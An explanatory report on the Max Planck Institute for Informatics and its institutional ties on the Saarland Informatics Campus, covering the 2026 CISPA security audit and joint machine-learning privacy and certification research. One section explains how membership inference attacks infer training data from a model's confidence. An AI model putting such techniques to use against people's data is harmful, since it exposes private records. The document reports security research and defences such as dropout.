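# The Max Planck Institute for Informatics on the Saarland Informatics Campus: its ties to CISPA, DFKI and MPI-SWS

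## The institutions on the campus and how they share professors and students

The Max Planck Institute for Informatics (MPI-INF) is a computer science research institute on the campus of Saarland University in Saarbrücken, the capital of the German state of Saarland. It belongs to the Max Planck Society, a publicly funded organisation that runs more than 80 institutes for basic research. MPI-INF shares the campus with the university's computer science department, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, which began inside the university and has since separated from it. Saarland Informatics Campus is the common name for the university's departments of computer science, mathematics and language science and the research institutes around them.

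In July 2026, the Saarland Informatics Campus (2026) reported about 2,600 students and 1,100 scientists, including more than 550 doctoral candidates. In December 2020, it had reported about 2,100 students, 800 scientists and more than 300 doctoral candidates (Saarland Informatics Campus, 2020). These figures are rough. A footnote in the 2026 overview dates its student count to 2019, and a later page still lists 400 doctoral candidates in computer science. The higher doctoral figure is more likely to be correct, since the Saarbrücken Graduate School of Computer Science, which looks after these candidates, also reports about 540.

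### Five institutions with different owners

| Institution | Founded | Legal form | Main funder | Kind of research | Who appoints or oversees the leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science department, Saarland University | 1969 (first chair) | Department of a public university | State of Saarland, plus outside grants | All of computer science, with teaching | A dean and a Faculty Council run the faculty |
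| MPI-INF | 1988 (work began in 1990) | Institute of the Max Planck Society | Max Planck Society | Basic research in computer science | The Max Planck Society appoints the directors |
| MPI-SWS | 2004 | Institute of the Max Planck Society | Max Planck Society | Basic research on software systems | The Max Planck Society appoints the directors |
| DFKI | 1988 | Non-profit company, a public-private partnership | Public project grants and industry contracts | Applied research in AI | A supervisory board with members from business and the Saarland government |
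| CISPA | 2011 at the university; Helmholtz centre from 2018 | Non-profit company | Federal government | Information security | Its shareholders, the federal government among them, and a supervisory board |

According to its *History*, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics (MPI-INF) came into being in 1988 and began work in 1990 under its founding director, Kurt Mehlhorn, so accounts differ on which year it started. It moved into its building on the campus in 1996. The university department has no comparable founding act, but its start is usually dated to 1969, when the state government offered the mathematician Günter Hotz the first regular chair in "applied mathematics and computer science".

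The two companies in the table differ in funding and ownership. DFKI gets most of its money from projects, and DFKI (2020) listed SAP, Volkswagen, Nvidia, Microsoft's German subsidiary and Saarland University itself among the shareholders. The federal government is a shareholder in CISPA and its main source of money. CISPA's accounts for 2025 record about 54.4 million euros in federal grants. The computer science department's basic budget is 6.3 million euros a year by the campus's own figures, and outside grants brought in another 23.5 million in 2017. The department's figures are old (the same ones appear in the 2020 overview), but the difference in scale is too large for that to matter much.

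MPI-INF has about 140 scientists, 91 of them doctoral students. They work in five departments, each led by a director, and three smaller independent research groups. Two of these units matter most for trustworthy AI, research on making AI systems robust, private, secure, explainable and open to human oversight. Bernt Schiele has led the Computer Vision and Machine Learning department since 2010. Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Christoph Weidenbach has led the Automation of Logic group since 2005. The group studies software that reasons logically by itself, which people can use to prove that a system behaves as it should.

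The two Max Planck institutes have the closest administrative tie on the campus. They stand side by side and, according to the website of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, share an administration, which includes the library and an international office, as well as scientific IT and technical services.

### How separate employers make one faculty

In the basic arrangement, a scientist keeps their post at the institute and the university gives them a professorial title, which lets them teach in its degree programmes and supervise its doctoral candidates. The institute continues to direct the research.

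There are several versions of the title, and they carry different weight. The campus's July 2026 overview has 62 professors in all:

- 35 are university professors in the computer science department. Three of them also serve as directors at DFKI, and four are on leave from the university to do research at CISPA.
- Ten are honorary professors "with equal corporate standing", a status in German university law that gives an outsider the membership rights of a regular professor. All ten come from the Max Planck institutes, six from MPI-INF and four from MPI-SWS. Schiele is one of them.
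- Eight are honorary professors without that standing. Five work at CISPA, among them the machine learning researcher Mario Fritz. Weidenbach of MPI-INF is also in this group, as are one scientist from MPI-SWS and one person from industry.
- Nine are co-opted, which means that they hold a chair in another subject, such as linguistics, medicine or law, and that the computer science department has taken them in as well.

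Co-option mainly ties computer science to the rest of the university, but it also extends to a few DFKI researchers. In November 2026, *ProfessorInnen der Informatik*, the Saarland Informatics Campus list of computer science professors, included three co-opted professors with DFKI posts: Josef van Genabith, Wolfgang Maaß and Roland Aydin. For the Max Planck institutes, the important status is the honorary professorship with equal standing. Seven of their directors held it in 2020, when the campus had 53 professors. The 2026 count of ten is slightly too high because it includes Gerhard Weikum, who retired as a director of MPI-INF in 2023.

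Antonio Krüger, Philipp Slusallek and Verena Wolf are primarily university professors and also lead research at DFKI. Similarly, Vera Demberg, a professor at the university, has headed a research group on multimodal language processing at MPI-INF since 2024.

The institutions share 24 degree programmes, including general computer science, cybersecurity, and data science and artificial intelligence. All the master's programmes have been taught in English since 2000, which helps institutes that recruit from abroad.

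The Max Planck institutes do not award degrees, so doctorates tie the institutes to the university more closely than teaching does. Under Saarland University's *Doctoral Degree Regulations for the Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science* (2023), the faculty keeps the register of candidates, appoints the examiners and confers the degree. Honorary professors are among those who may supervise candidates, so Schiele and Weidenbach at MPI-INF and Fritz at CISPA can all do so, though none of them works for the university.

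### From application to degree

One way for a student with a master's degree to do a doctorate on computer vision in Schiele's department is through the International Max Planck Research School on Trustworthy Computing (IMPRS-TRUST). MPI-INF and MPI-SWS run the programme with the computer science departments of Saarland University and of RPTU, the university in Kaiserslautern, where MPI-SWS has its second site. The programme began in 2020. Its predecessor, IMPRS-CS, ran from 2001 to 2019 and did not include Kaiserslautern.

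Students apply to IMPRS-TRUST online by 30 June or 31 December. Shortlisted applicants give a 15-minute research talk in February or August, usually by video, and answer questions. According to IMPRS-TRUST's *Admissions*, both partner universities take part in the selection, so a Max Planck institute does not fill these places alone. Successful applicants receive full funding for living expenses and fees.

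Students admitted to the IMPRS also become members of the Saarbrücken Graduate School of Computer Science, which Saarland University set up in 2007. The graduate school is responsible for every doctoral candidate in computer science at the university, and it processes IMPRS students' admission at the same time as the IMPRS makes its own decision.

Students then enter a preparation phase, in which they take courses, do a first piece of research and finish with a qualifying exam. In IMPRS-TRUST's *Preparation Phase*, the exam is compulsory even for students who skip the courses. At the Graduate School, the phase can last up to four semesters for students who arrive with a bachelor's degree, and can take zero semesters for those who have a German master's degree and already have an adviser.

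After the exam, the student applies to the dean to join the faculty's register of doctoral candidates. The application requires a supervisor's written consent, a supervision agreement and the name of an academic mentor. Schiele can sign as supervisor because of the honorary professorship. The student then enrols at Saarland University and must stay enrolled until the doctorate is finished, while working day to day in a Max Planck building with Max Planck colleagues. According to IMPRS-TRUST's *Program Structure*, scientists at the two institutes and their colleagues at the university departments jointly supervise the projects.

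Doctoral candidates agree to name Saarland University as one of their institutions, where appropriate, when they publish or speak. A paper that lists both MPI-INF and the university may therefore come from a single research group with one enrolled doctoral student, so shared affiliations alone are weak evidence that two groups worked together.

The regulations expect the research to take three years, and more than five only in exceptional cases. When the student submits the dissertation, the faculty's Doctoral Committee appoints at least two examiners, one of whom must not have supervised the work. A public defence follows. The degree is a doctorate in natural sciences or in engineering, and it comes from Saarland University. (A student who had enrolled in Kaiserslautern would get the degree from there.)

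DFKI and CISPA do not help run IMPRS-TRUST, but both are partners of the Graduate School, which makes it the doctoral body that all five institutions share. CISPA takes applications for its doctoral posts directly.

### Fellows

Honorary professorships go to directors and senior scientists, so the leader of a young research group at a Max Planck institute could guide a doctoral student every day without having the right to be the official supervisor. The faculty solved this problem with the "Saarland University Associate Fellowship". Saarland University (2023) issued regulations for the fellowship in December 2023, and they came into force early in 2024.

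Group leaders at MPI-INF, MPI-SWS, DFKI and CISPA can apply for a fellowship that lets them supervise doctoral candidates. They need qualifications at least equal to a junior professor's, normally two years' experience since their own doctorate, some earlier involvement with the faculty, and the written support of one of its professors. The Faculty Council decides on applications. In return, a Fellow must do about 50 hours of work a semester for the faculty, which can be joint research, student recruitment or teaching. The fellowship runs for five years, after which the council can make it permanent. It lapses if the Fellow leaves the institute, but doctoral candidates who are already registered have five years to finish with the same supervisor.

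The Saarland Informatics Campus announced the first appointments in *Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science at Saarland University appoints first "Fellows"*, which described the fellowship as a chance to become an official member of the university. Under the regulations, Fellows gain only the right to supervise doctorates, and they need a separate teaching assignment to teach a course. The right to supervise is still useful to group leaders because doctoral students do much of a group's research.

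Five of the first six Fellows came from MPI-INF and one from MPI-SWS. By November 2026 there were eleven: five at MPI-SWS, four at MPI-INF, one at DFKI and one in the university department. CISPA had none, although its group leaders are eligible. Many of them appear on the faculty's list under "other faculty" instead. Jan Eric Lenssen, one of the first six, used to lead a group at MPI-INF and is now a professor in the department.

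### The cluster of excellence, 2007–2019

Much of this cooperation took shape in an earlier joint programme, the Cluster of Excellence on Multimodal Computing and Interaction. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the main public funder of university research in Germany, set it up in 2007 and renewed it in 2012. "Multimodal" refers to information in several forms, such as text, speech, images and video. The cluster's researchers wanted computers to organise and search such material, and to interact with people through it, while protecting privacy.

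The members of the Cluster of Excellence on Multimodal Computing and Interaction were the university's departments of computer science and of language science, its Center for Bioinformatics, MPI-INF, MPI-SWS and DFKI. CISPA, which started in 2011, later joined as a cooperation partner. The cluster was formally a university programme, but its speaker was Hans-Peter Seidel, a director at MPI-INF. "The Cluster of Excellence on Multimodal Computing and Interaction" traces the present campus to this group.

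Most of the money went to young researchers. The cluster hired 43 leaders of independent research groups and says that all but one, whose group was still running, later received offers of faculty positions. It also reports an "unusual amount of collaboration" among its members, but this is its own assessment, and the hiring record is better evidence of what the programme did. Security and privacy formed one of the cluster's nine research areas. Researchers in another area, visual computing, had begun to study the privacy and security problems of machine learning itself, a subject that MPI-INF and CISPA scientists later shared.

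DFG funding, the main source of money for new groups of this kind, ended in 2019. The university kept the cluster as a permanent body, and in December 2020 the campus still counted it among its five research institutes. The July 2026 overview lists the Saarbrücken Research Center for Visual Computing, Interaction and Artificial Intelligence in its place. This partnership between MPI-INF and Google began in 2022 under Christian Theobalt, with Schiele as co-director. The cluster's old building, E1 7, now has offices for university professors and CISPA researchers.

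## CISPA's separation from the university and the 2026 security audit

CISPA started at Saarland University in 2011 as a federally funded competence centre for IT security, with Michael Backes as founding director. By the end of 2025 it was a separate national research centre with 705 staff. In September 2026 auditors concluded that it had protected its data poorly, and Backes left.

### Leaving the university

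The separation began in 2018. In a blog post that January, Andreas Zeller, who had been professor of software engineering at the university for 16 years, announced a move to CISPA. The centre was about to leave the university and join the Helmholtz Association, the organisation of Germany's large national research centres, and had base funding for 500 researchers. Zeller kept the title of professor and a reduced teaching load at the university, which advertised for a successor.

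When he left, Zeller also promised undiminished loyalty to the campus. The arrangement has lasted in practice, as the department still has four professors on leave at CISPA.

Some accounts date the new centre to 2018 and others to 2019 because the legal steps took about a year. According to CISPA's governance report for 2024, *Bericht zum Public Corporate Governance Kodex des Bundes*, the supervisory board formed in December 2018 and the centre became a full Helmholtz member in 2019.

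The federal government pays 90 per cent of the centre's basic grant and Saarland pays 10 per cent. The grant came to 56.3 million euros in 2025, up from 47.4 million the year before, according to CISPA's annual accounts (*Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*). CISPA's staff costs rose from 25.3 million euros in 2022 to 48.9 million in 2025. The 705 staff include administrators, so the figure is not comparable with the 500 researchers in Zeller's post. At the end of 2025 CISPA had 43 lead scientists, whom it calls "faculty".

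Since 2023 CISPA has received extra funds under a programme for core computer science, cybersecurity and trustworthy AI, which it uses to expand research that combines security and AI. It has also opened outposts with 13 people in Hannover, seven in Dortmund and five in Stuttgart. The Hannover and Dortmund outposts are based on agreements with the local universities, so Saarland University is no longer the only university that shares a location with CISPA.

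Saarland pays a small part of CISPA's running costs but has committed a large sum to its buildings. At the end of 2023 the state government announced about 350 million euros for a new CISPA research campus, and in September 2025 it made a binding commitment to pay up to that amount. This is about six times CISPA's basic grant for 2025. By the end of 2025 CISPA had signed building contracts worth 259 million euros, with payments due between 2026 and 2029.

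### Who supervised the new centre

As a company, CISPA answers to its two owners, the federal government and Saarland. Its managing directors run the business on their own responsibility. The supervisory board checks that they act lawfully and spend sensibly, and decides on general research goals and the most important financial matters.

The university's influence over CISPA has shrunk. University president Manfred Schmitt sat on CISPA's board until the end of March 2024, and the published member lists for 2024 and 2025 show nobody from the university after that. Backes, whom the university and CISPA had appointed jointly, remained a personal link between them. In 2024 CISPA paid the university about 42,700 euros towards the director's pension. Backes therefore probably remained a university professor throughout, and leaving CISPA need not end that post.

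The board supervised CISPA lightly. It met twice in 2024 and had no audit committee. In its governance report, CISPA argued that two meetings were enough because it agreed its budget with its funders in advance and sent the board a written report every quarter. The governance report also lists compliance management among the points on which CISPA departed from the federal code for state-owned companies. CISPA said its compliance system was still developing as the centre grew.

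In 2024 CISPA gave staff an online course on the basics of export control and joined five other Helmholtz centres in a tender for software that checks names against sanctions lists. This was late for a centre of its kind, since its board had first met six years earlier, but the joint tender suggests that other centres were no further ahead.

The federal seat on the board also changed hands shortly before the affair. Tina Klüwer, a head of department at the research ministry, held it until September 2025. Karl-Eugen Huthmacher, a retired state secretary, then took over and became chairman in November. From then on, no serving official of the ministry that provided most of CISPA's funding sat on the board. CISPA and the ministry remained in close contact. In its entry in the Lobbyregister, parliament's register of lobbyists (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), CISPA reported that its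 lobbying consisted of talks with ministry officials who also represented its federal owner or sat on its board.

### Whether CISPA belongs to the campus

Several of the Saarland Informatics Campus's web pages omit CISPA from their lists of member institutions. *Saarland, a place for innovation*, for instance, lists the university, DFKI, the two Max Planck institutes and the Center for Bioinformatics. Further down, it recommends CISPA to companies as a security centre "on campus". That passage uses CISPA's name from its university years, Center for IT-Security, Privacy and Accountability, so it probably predates the separation.

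The page does not explain why CISPA is omitted. Its separation from the university may be the reason, although the list includes DFKI and the Max Planck institutes, which are also legally independent of the university. CISPA takes part in particular joint arrangements, such as the Graduate School and the honorary professorships, but the campus does not count it as a member.

### The allegations of June 2026

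On 18 June 2026 the business newspaper Handelsblatt reported that CISPA was cooperating with scientists from China to a worrying extent, and that sensitive data and expertise on AI and cybersecurity could have reached China. *Rehlinger: Vorwürfe gegen Cispa zügig aufklären* (Knauth, 2026) summarises the report, according to which 18 of the 19 members of a research group on security, privacy and AI were of Chinese origin, and another group, on machine learning and privacy, consisted entirely of Chinese scientists. The newspaper also pointed to a 2017 Chinese law that obliges citizens to work with the intelligence services if required.

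The researchers' nationality is not evidence that any of them did anything wrong. The law applies to every Chinese citizen, so it does not help identify who, if anyone, passed on research. Deutschlandfunk's *Vorwürfe gegen das CISPA* (2026) reported a more specific allegation, that some researchers at the centre had links to Chinese universities close to the military.

On 22 June, four days after the Handelsblatt report, CISPA's owners ordered a special audit by outside investigators and relieved Backes of operational duties for the time being. All research projects with Chinese partners were to pause until the audit ended. The auditors had to establish whether security-related results had reached foreign bodies and whether anyone had broken the law. Anke Rehlinger, the premier of Saarland and deputy chair of CISPA's board, called an outside investigation the fastest and most reliable way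 to clear the matter up, and said the whole procedure was meant to protect CISPA from harm.

The security concerns were older than the newspaper report. In August the Greens, an opposition party in the federal parliament, put 25 questions to the government. Asar, Lübcke and colleagues (2026), in *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland*, introduced them with a chronology that draws partly on the ministry's own earlier answers:

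- In 2023, the ministry's answers suggest, security agencies told it that they still had concerns about CISPA. The ministry then apparently asked the centre for a research security strategy.
- On 2 June 2026 the ministry publicly held out the prospect of about 45 million euros more a year for CISPA, which would raise the 2025 basic grant by about 80 per cent.
- On 10 June CISPA presented its research security strategy to the supervisory board for the first time.
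- On 18 June the Handelsblatt report appeared.

If this is right, CISPA took about three years to produce the strategy, and the ministry offered it a large increase before the board had seen a strategy. The Greens have a political interest in making the ministry look careless, but the dates are specific and the ministry could easily have disputed them. The Greens also asked whether the audit would cover the ministry's conduct on the supervisory board, which was a reasonable question because the ministry represented one of the two owners that had ordered the audit.

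Asar and colleagues also asked whether CISPA had received money from Chinese state programmes since 2019, and how many of its researchers had scholarships from the China Scholarship Council, a state body whose rules, according to the question, demand loyalty to the state. They asked whether anyone had checked joint papers against export-control law before publication. The papers in question dealt with manipulating AI models, backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and weaknesses in firmware (the software built into devices). Such research is hard to regulate because a paper that describes an attack to help defenders also shows attackers how to carry it out. These questions are not findings, and the Greens based many of them on press reports.

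### What the auditors found

The accounting firm KPMG carried out the audit with a forensic team and delivered its final report of about 400 pages on 22 September. Dorothee Bär, the federal research minister, briefed parliament's research committee the next day. She said a legal review required the ministry to classify the full report as confidential, so the public has only a summary and some quotations.

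Löw (2026), in *Prüfbericht wirft IT-Forschungszentrum Cispa Mängel vor*, reported that the auditors judged CISPA to have protected data and trade secrets inadequately, and to have cooperated and published with "risky" people and institutions from China. They could neither confirm nor rule out that security-related knowledge had left the centre, because the data available at CISPA were inconclusive. However, they found that the ways into the centre's research network would have made an outflow possible at any time. Bär said that the doors at a centre for information security had stood "wide open". Parliament's own notice, *Bär stellt erste Ergebnisse der CISPA-Sonderprüfung vor* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), gives the same result on the outflow.

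Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer (2026), in *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit*, report that the auditors also found shortcomings in the centre's leadership. They cite a 23 September post by the science journalist Jan-Martin Wiarda that describes CISPA's organisation and technical measures as "in no way" adequate to protect trade secrets from unauthorised disclosure abroad.

The auditors lacked the data to tell whether material had left CISPA, so their finding on the outflow neither shows that anyone took anything nor clears CISPA. An organisation with open access and poor records could lose material without leaving a trace. The finding about the network is firmer, since auditors can examine access rights directly. The finding about risky partners depends on how KPMG defined risk, which outsiders cannot check while the report is confidential. One tool for judging such risk is the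 China Defence Universities Tracker, a database from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The Greens had asked what else German research organisations use.

The audit cost the federal government about 1.7 million euros, according to *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung* (2026), which took the figure from a government answer in November. This is about 3 per cent of CISPA's basic grant for 2025.

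### Backes's departure and the reorganisation

Backes's departure became public on 24 September, the day after Bär's briefing, in Rhein-Zeitung's *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026). The federal government and Saarland then began reorganising the centre. Markus Weißkopf of the research-policy news service Research.Table, cited by Henschel and colleagues, described the overall effect as a shift of power from CISPA's management to its owners, and so to politicians. One clear example is Bär's announcement that the ministry would again fill the federal seat on the supervisory board itself, which reverses the change of September 2025.

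Saarland University had no formal say in the suspension or the audit because it is not one of CISPA's owners and by then had no seat on the board. If CISPA had still been a university centre, its director would have answered to the university, which would have had to deal with the allegations itself. The separation gave CISPA more money and more independence from the university, but it also put the centre under two governments that could suspend its director within days.

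### Research security and academic freedom

In Handelsblatt, Minister Bär concluded from the case that German science urgently needed to make research security more professional, especially for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Alicia Hennig, a specialist on China, took a similar view in an interview for the Institute for Security and Development Policy's *What Does the CISPA Case Tell Us About Research Security* (2026). In the passage that Henschel and colleagues quote, she saw a certain inertia about security risks, above all in academia, where the ideal of open science still dominates.

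Backes replied on LinkedIn that people had different ideas of how research works. Backes wrote that exchanging information within a cooperation both sides have deliberately entered is the main purpose of science, not a fault or a violation.

Backes's argument about open science answers one part of the audit well. When scientists publish a paper with Chinese co-authors, anyone in the world can read it, so it makes little sense to call the paper itself a leak, though the co-authors may still learn things that aren't published, such as data or methods. But the argument does not address the finding about the network. In a deliberate cooperation, CISPA chooses what to share and with whom, and it cannot make that choice if others can enter its network at any time. Someone could therefore accept all of Backes's argument and still think that CISPA should have controlled access to its own systems.

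By early October an unpublished "10-point plan" for research security was circulating. Wiarda wrote in a post of 5 October that putting it into practice "in its present state" would be an attack on the institutional autonomy of research organisations and would call the traditional relationship between the state and science into question. Wiarda also argued that the plan contradicts the May 2025 recommendations on science and security from the German Science and Humanities Council, which advises the federal and state governments. This criticism is hard to judge without seeing the plan, and a revised version might meet some of the objections.

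Secrecy has made the dispute harder to settle. The research committee discussed the affair again on 7 October in closed session, and the opposition objected. Ronzheimer (2026), in *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker*, called this "galloping" secrecy in research policy. The ministry has a fair reason to withhold details of network weaknesses, but the classification also covers the evidence that researchers elsewhere would need to see which partnerships the auditors objected to and why.

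Weißkopf expects the case to have consequences for every research institution in Germany, which would include the other institutes on the campus. The audit did not cover MPI-INF, MPI-SWS or DFKI, but they also work on AI and software and recruit from abroad. The government had already announced a service office for a national research security platform, due in autumn 2026.

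## Mario Fritz's move to CISPA and the machine learning research that the two institutes share

Mario Fritz moved from MPI-INF to CISPA in 2018, as CISPA was leaving the university. He had spent about seven years in Bernt Schiele's computer vision department, and the two have continued to publish together. Their papers have a senior author at each institute, so they are stronger evidence of joint research than shared affiliations alone.

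### Fritz's career and other moves

Fritz studied in Erlangen, earned a doctorate at TU Darmstadt and was a postdoctoral researcher in Berkeley from 2008 to 2010. According to Fritz's CISPA CV, Fritz was a senior researcher at MPI-INF from 2011 to 2018, led a research group there, and has been on CISPA's faculty since 2018. The CV also lists a professorship at Saarland University from 2019, which is honorary.

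Fritz's move is the only documented one directly from MPI-INF to CISPA. The other documented moves on the campus, by Andreas Zeller and Jan Eric Lenssen, were from or to the university's computer science department.

### Privacy in photographs

Fritz was already working on privacy before the move. In 2016 Fritz and Schiele co-wrote a paper on taking photos while respecting people's privacy, and another on recognising people whose faces are not visible. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, all at MPI-INF, published *Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor* in 2017. They wanted software that would warn people before they posted a photo that revealed more than they intended. Social networks already had privacy settings for things like profile data, but protecting a number plate in the background of a photo requires software that can find number plates.

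The researchers drew up a list of private details from European and American privacy rules and the policies of social networks. The final list had 68 labels, including faces, tattoos, passports and one label for "safe" pictures. Annotators applied the labels to 22,167 photos, nearly all from Flickr. The researchers then asked 305 people online to rate, from 1 to 5, how violated they would feel if they accidentally shared each kind of detail. The answers varied so much that the researchers sorted people into 30 profiles.

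In a smaller study with 50 responses, people looked at sample photos, imagined being the person in them, and said how comfortable they would be sharing them. They then stated their preferences in words. The two sets of answers often differed. People tended to underrate the risk in family photos and in pictures of cars with readable plates, and to overrate it in some photos that showed a name or birthplace, perhaps because many of those photos showed official documents.

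Orekondy and colleagues built two models to predict these risks. The first estimates how likely each private detail is to be in the photo, multiplies that by how much the user minds, and takes the highest result. The second predicts the risk score directly. The second model was off from people's stated preferences by 1.03 points on average, while people's own judgments of the photos were off by 1.1. The first model was off by 1.27 points, but it was better than people at picking out the sensitive photos.

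Orekondy and colleagues concluded that their models beat human judgement. Their measures support this, but the lead in average error is small and each model performs best on a different measure. Some of the human "error" may also come from how the questions were worded, since one asked about comfort and the other about violation.

### Membership inference

By June 2018 Fritz was publishing from CISPA with its founding director, Michael Backes. They studied membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has the disease.

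Such attacks work because a model is often more confident about examples it was trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) had shown that they could work against commercial services when the attacker could see only the model's answers. The method mostly relied on several imitation models and on data similar to the original training data.

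*ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker needs much less. It removed the requirements one at a time, until the attacker had no imitation model and looked only at how confident the target model was. It tested the attacks on eight datasets, including photos, news posts and shopping records. Fritz and Backes are the last two authors, and nobody on the paper has an MPI-INF address.

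Their best-known result is for CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photos in 100 categories. With a single imitation model, the attack was right about 95 per cent of the records it flagged as training data, and it found 95 per cent of the training records in the test. Guessing would have been right about half the time. When they trained the imitation model on newsgroup posts instead of photos, the figures fell only to 94 and 93 per cent.

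The attack would probably be less successful against a well-trained model. The CIFAR-100 classifier was only 22 per cent accurate, so it had probably memorised much of its training data, and the attack exploits memorisation. Salem and colleagues linked differences in the attack's success between datasets to how far each model had overfitted, or learned its examples too closely. They also tested dropout, a common training technique that reduces memorisation by randomly switching off connections in the network. Dropout cut the attack's two figures to about 60 per cent and lowered the classifier's accuracy by one percentage point.

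CISPA's *Mario Fritz* lists a 2021 follow-up, *ML-Doctor*, a broader assessment of attacks that extract information from models, again with Backes, Salem and Zhang. A newer CISPA project, "DataProvenance4GenAI", may also be related. Judging by its name, it concerns where the data behind generative AI comes from. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *ERC Starting Grant für Adam Dziedzic* (2026) announced European Research Council funding for the project in November 2026.

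### Joint papers after the move

Fritz and Schiele kept writing papers together after 2018. Fritz's publication list has 17 works from 2021, and Schiele co-wrote four of them. Two of these are about image models that are easier to inspect, one is about how pedestrians and vehicles interact, and one is about predicting actions. Backes co-wrote two others, both on the security of machine learning. None of the 17 has both Schiele and Backes as co-authors, so in 2021 Fritz seems to have done vision research with MPI-INF and security research with CISPA.

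The two lines of research were combined in work on certification, which mathematically guarantees that an output stays the same under every input change up to a stated size. Alaa Anani, who is affiliated with both institutes, is the first author of three papers on certification with Tobias Lorenz, Schiele and Fritz. The papers appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2024 paper certified segmentation, the task of giving every pixel in an image a label such as "road" or "sky". The 2025 paper applied the same mathematics to explanations.

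### Certified explanations

An attribution map is a common way to explain an image classifier's output. If the classifier labels a photo "fish", the map highlights the pixels that contributed most to that label. These maps are fragile. A change too slight for a person to notice can make the map look completely different, even though the classifier still labels the photo "fish".

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, made the maps certifiable by turning them into a labelling task:

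1. Compute the attribution map, then label the top K per cent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". The map now looks like the output of a segmentation model with two classes.
2. Make 100 copies of the photo, add random noise to each, and compute the labels again for every copy.
3. For each pixel, test whether one label would win in more than 75 per cent of all possible noisy copies. If so, certify that label. If not, abstain and mark the pixel grey.

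This is randomized smoothing. The idea is that if a label wins by a wide margin under random noise, then a small deliberate change to the photo can't overturn the majority. The size of change that it can withstand is the certified radius:

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the noise level and p is the lower bound on the probability of the top answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R ≈ 0.32. With p = 0.99, it is about 2.33, so R ≈ 0.58. At p = 0.5 the radius is zero, because another answer could be equally likely.

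The larger radius also takes more computation. Establishing p = 0.9 with 99.9 per cent confidence requires at least 66 noisy copies that all agree, while p = 0.99 requires at least 688.

In the pixel-level method, the 75 per cent threshold replaces p, so every certified pixel has the same radius. With the paper's standard noise level of 0.15, R is about 0.10, which is a very small change. The radius measures the total change across the image (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and a photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If those values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an attacker could alter only about 650 of them by one step on the standard 256-step scale before exceeding the radius. Anani and colleagues also tried radii of 0.17 and 0.22, but these need more noise, and the share of certified pixels fell for most methods.

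The guarantee applies to the smoothed map of important and unimportant pixels, but the finer scores in the original map can still change. It holds with 99.9 per cent confidence because the method estimates the votes from a sample.

#### Results for 12 methods

The researchers tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers (four convolutional networks and one vision transformer). They left two of the methods out of the transformer tests because those were hard to adapt. They used 100 photos that two of the classifiers had labelled with high confidence, so the results could be worse on ambiguous pictures.

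They measured the share of pixels that they could certify. To test whether the certified pixels were in the right place, they put four photos of different things in a two-by-two grid and checked what share of the "important" pixels fell in the correct photo, where chance would give 25 per cent. They also deleted the important pixels to see whether the classifier lost confidence.

Two methods had the best balance. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the classifier's score back through the network, layer by layer. RISE covers the photo with thousands of random masks and records how the classifier's answer changes. When only the top 10 per cent of pixels were kept, both methods put nearly all of them in the correct photo. RISE takes a lot of computation, though, because it used 6,000 masks for each map, so 100 noisy copies of one photo require about 600,000 runs of the classifier.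 Most other methods that trace the answer back to individual pixels had almost no certifiable pixels at that level of detail.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. In the paper, two gradient-based methods applied to the last layer of the convolutional networks had the highest share of certified pixels of all, but their maps were an almost constant grid pattern and found the correct photo no better than chance. A program that always marked the top left corner of a photo as important would pass the stability test perfectly. Someone who relies on a certified map therefore knows that a tiny change to the photo would not have altered the map, but still needs other evidence that the highlighted pixels are the real reason for the answer.

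Anani and colleagues included the deletion test for this reason, but it can also be misleading. Deleting the pixels from the grid pattern made the classifier's confidence drop sharply, probably because the holes themselves disrupted its classification.

### Certified circuits

An attribution map shows which parts of a photo mattered, but not what happened inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this by looking for circuits, small parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. To find a circuit for crocodiles, they run crocodile photos through the network and keep the components that matter most. If they swap a few of the photos for other crocodile photos, though, they may get a different circuit.

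Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of vote to address this in *Certified Circuits*. Its authors include Schiele and Jonas Fischer from MPI-INF and Lorenz and Fritz from CISPA. They randomly delete photos from the example set, rather than adding noise to a photo, then search for the circuit again, and repeat this 1,000 times. In the standard setting for images, they delete each photo with 60 per cent probability and keep a component only if it would appear in more than 95 per cent of runs.

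The guarantee is that the certified circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or swaps up to r examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

τ is the vote threshold and p_del the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6 this comes to 1.17, which rounds down to 1. The standard guarantee for images therefore covers a single changed photo. With larger example sets the authors reached 59.

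Certified circuits were also smaller and scored better. These are the best results for ResNet-101, an image classifier, with circuits found on the standard ImageNet photos:

| Test photos | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of ordinary circuit | Accuracy of certified circuit | Share of components kept, ordinary and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% and 34% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photos) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% and 42% |
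| OOD-CV (unusual views and settings) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% and 27% |
| ImageNet-A (photos that often fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% and 34% |

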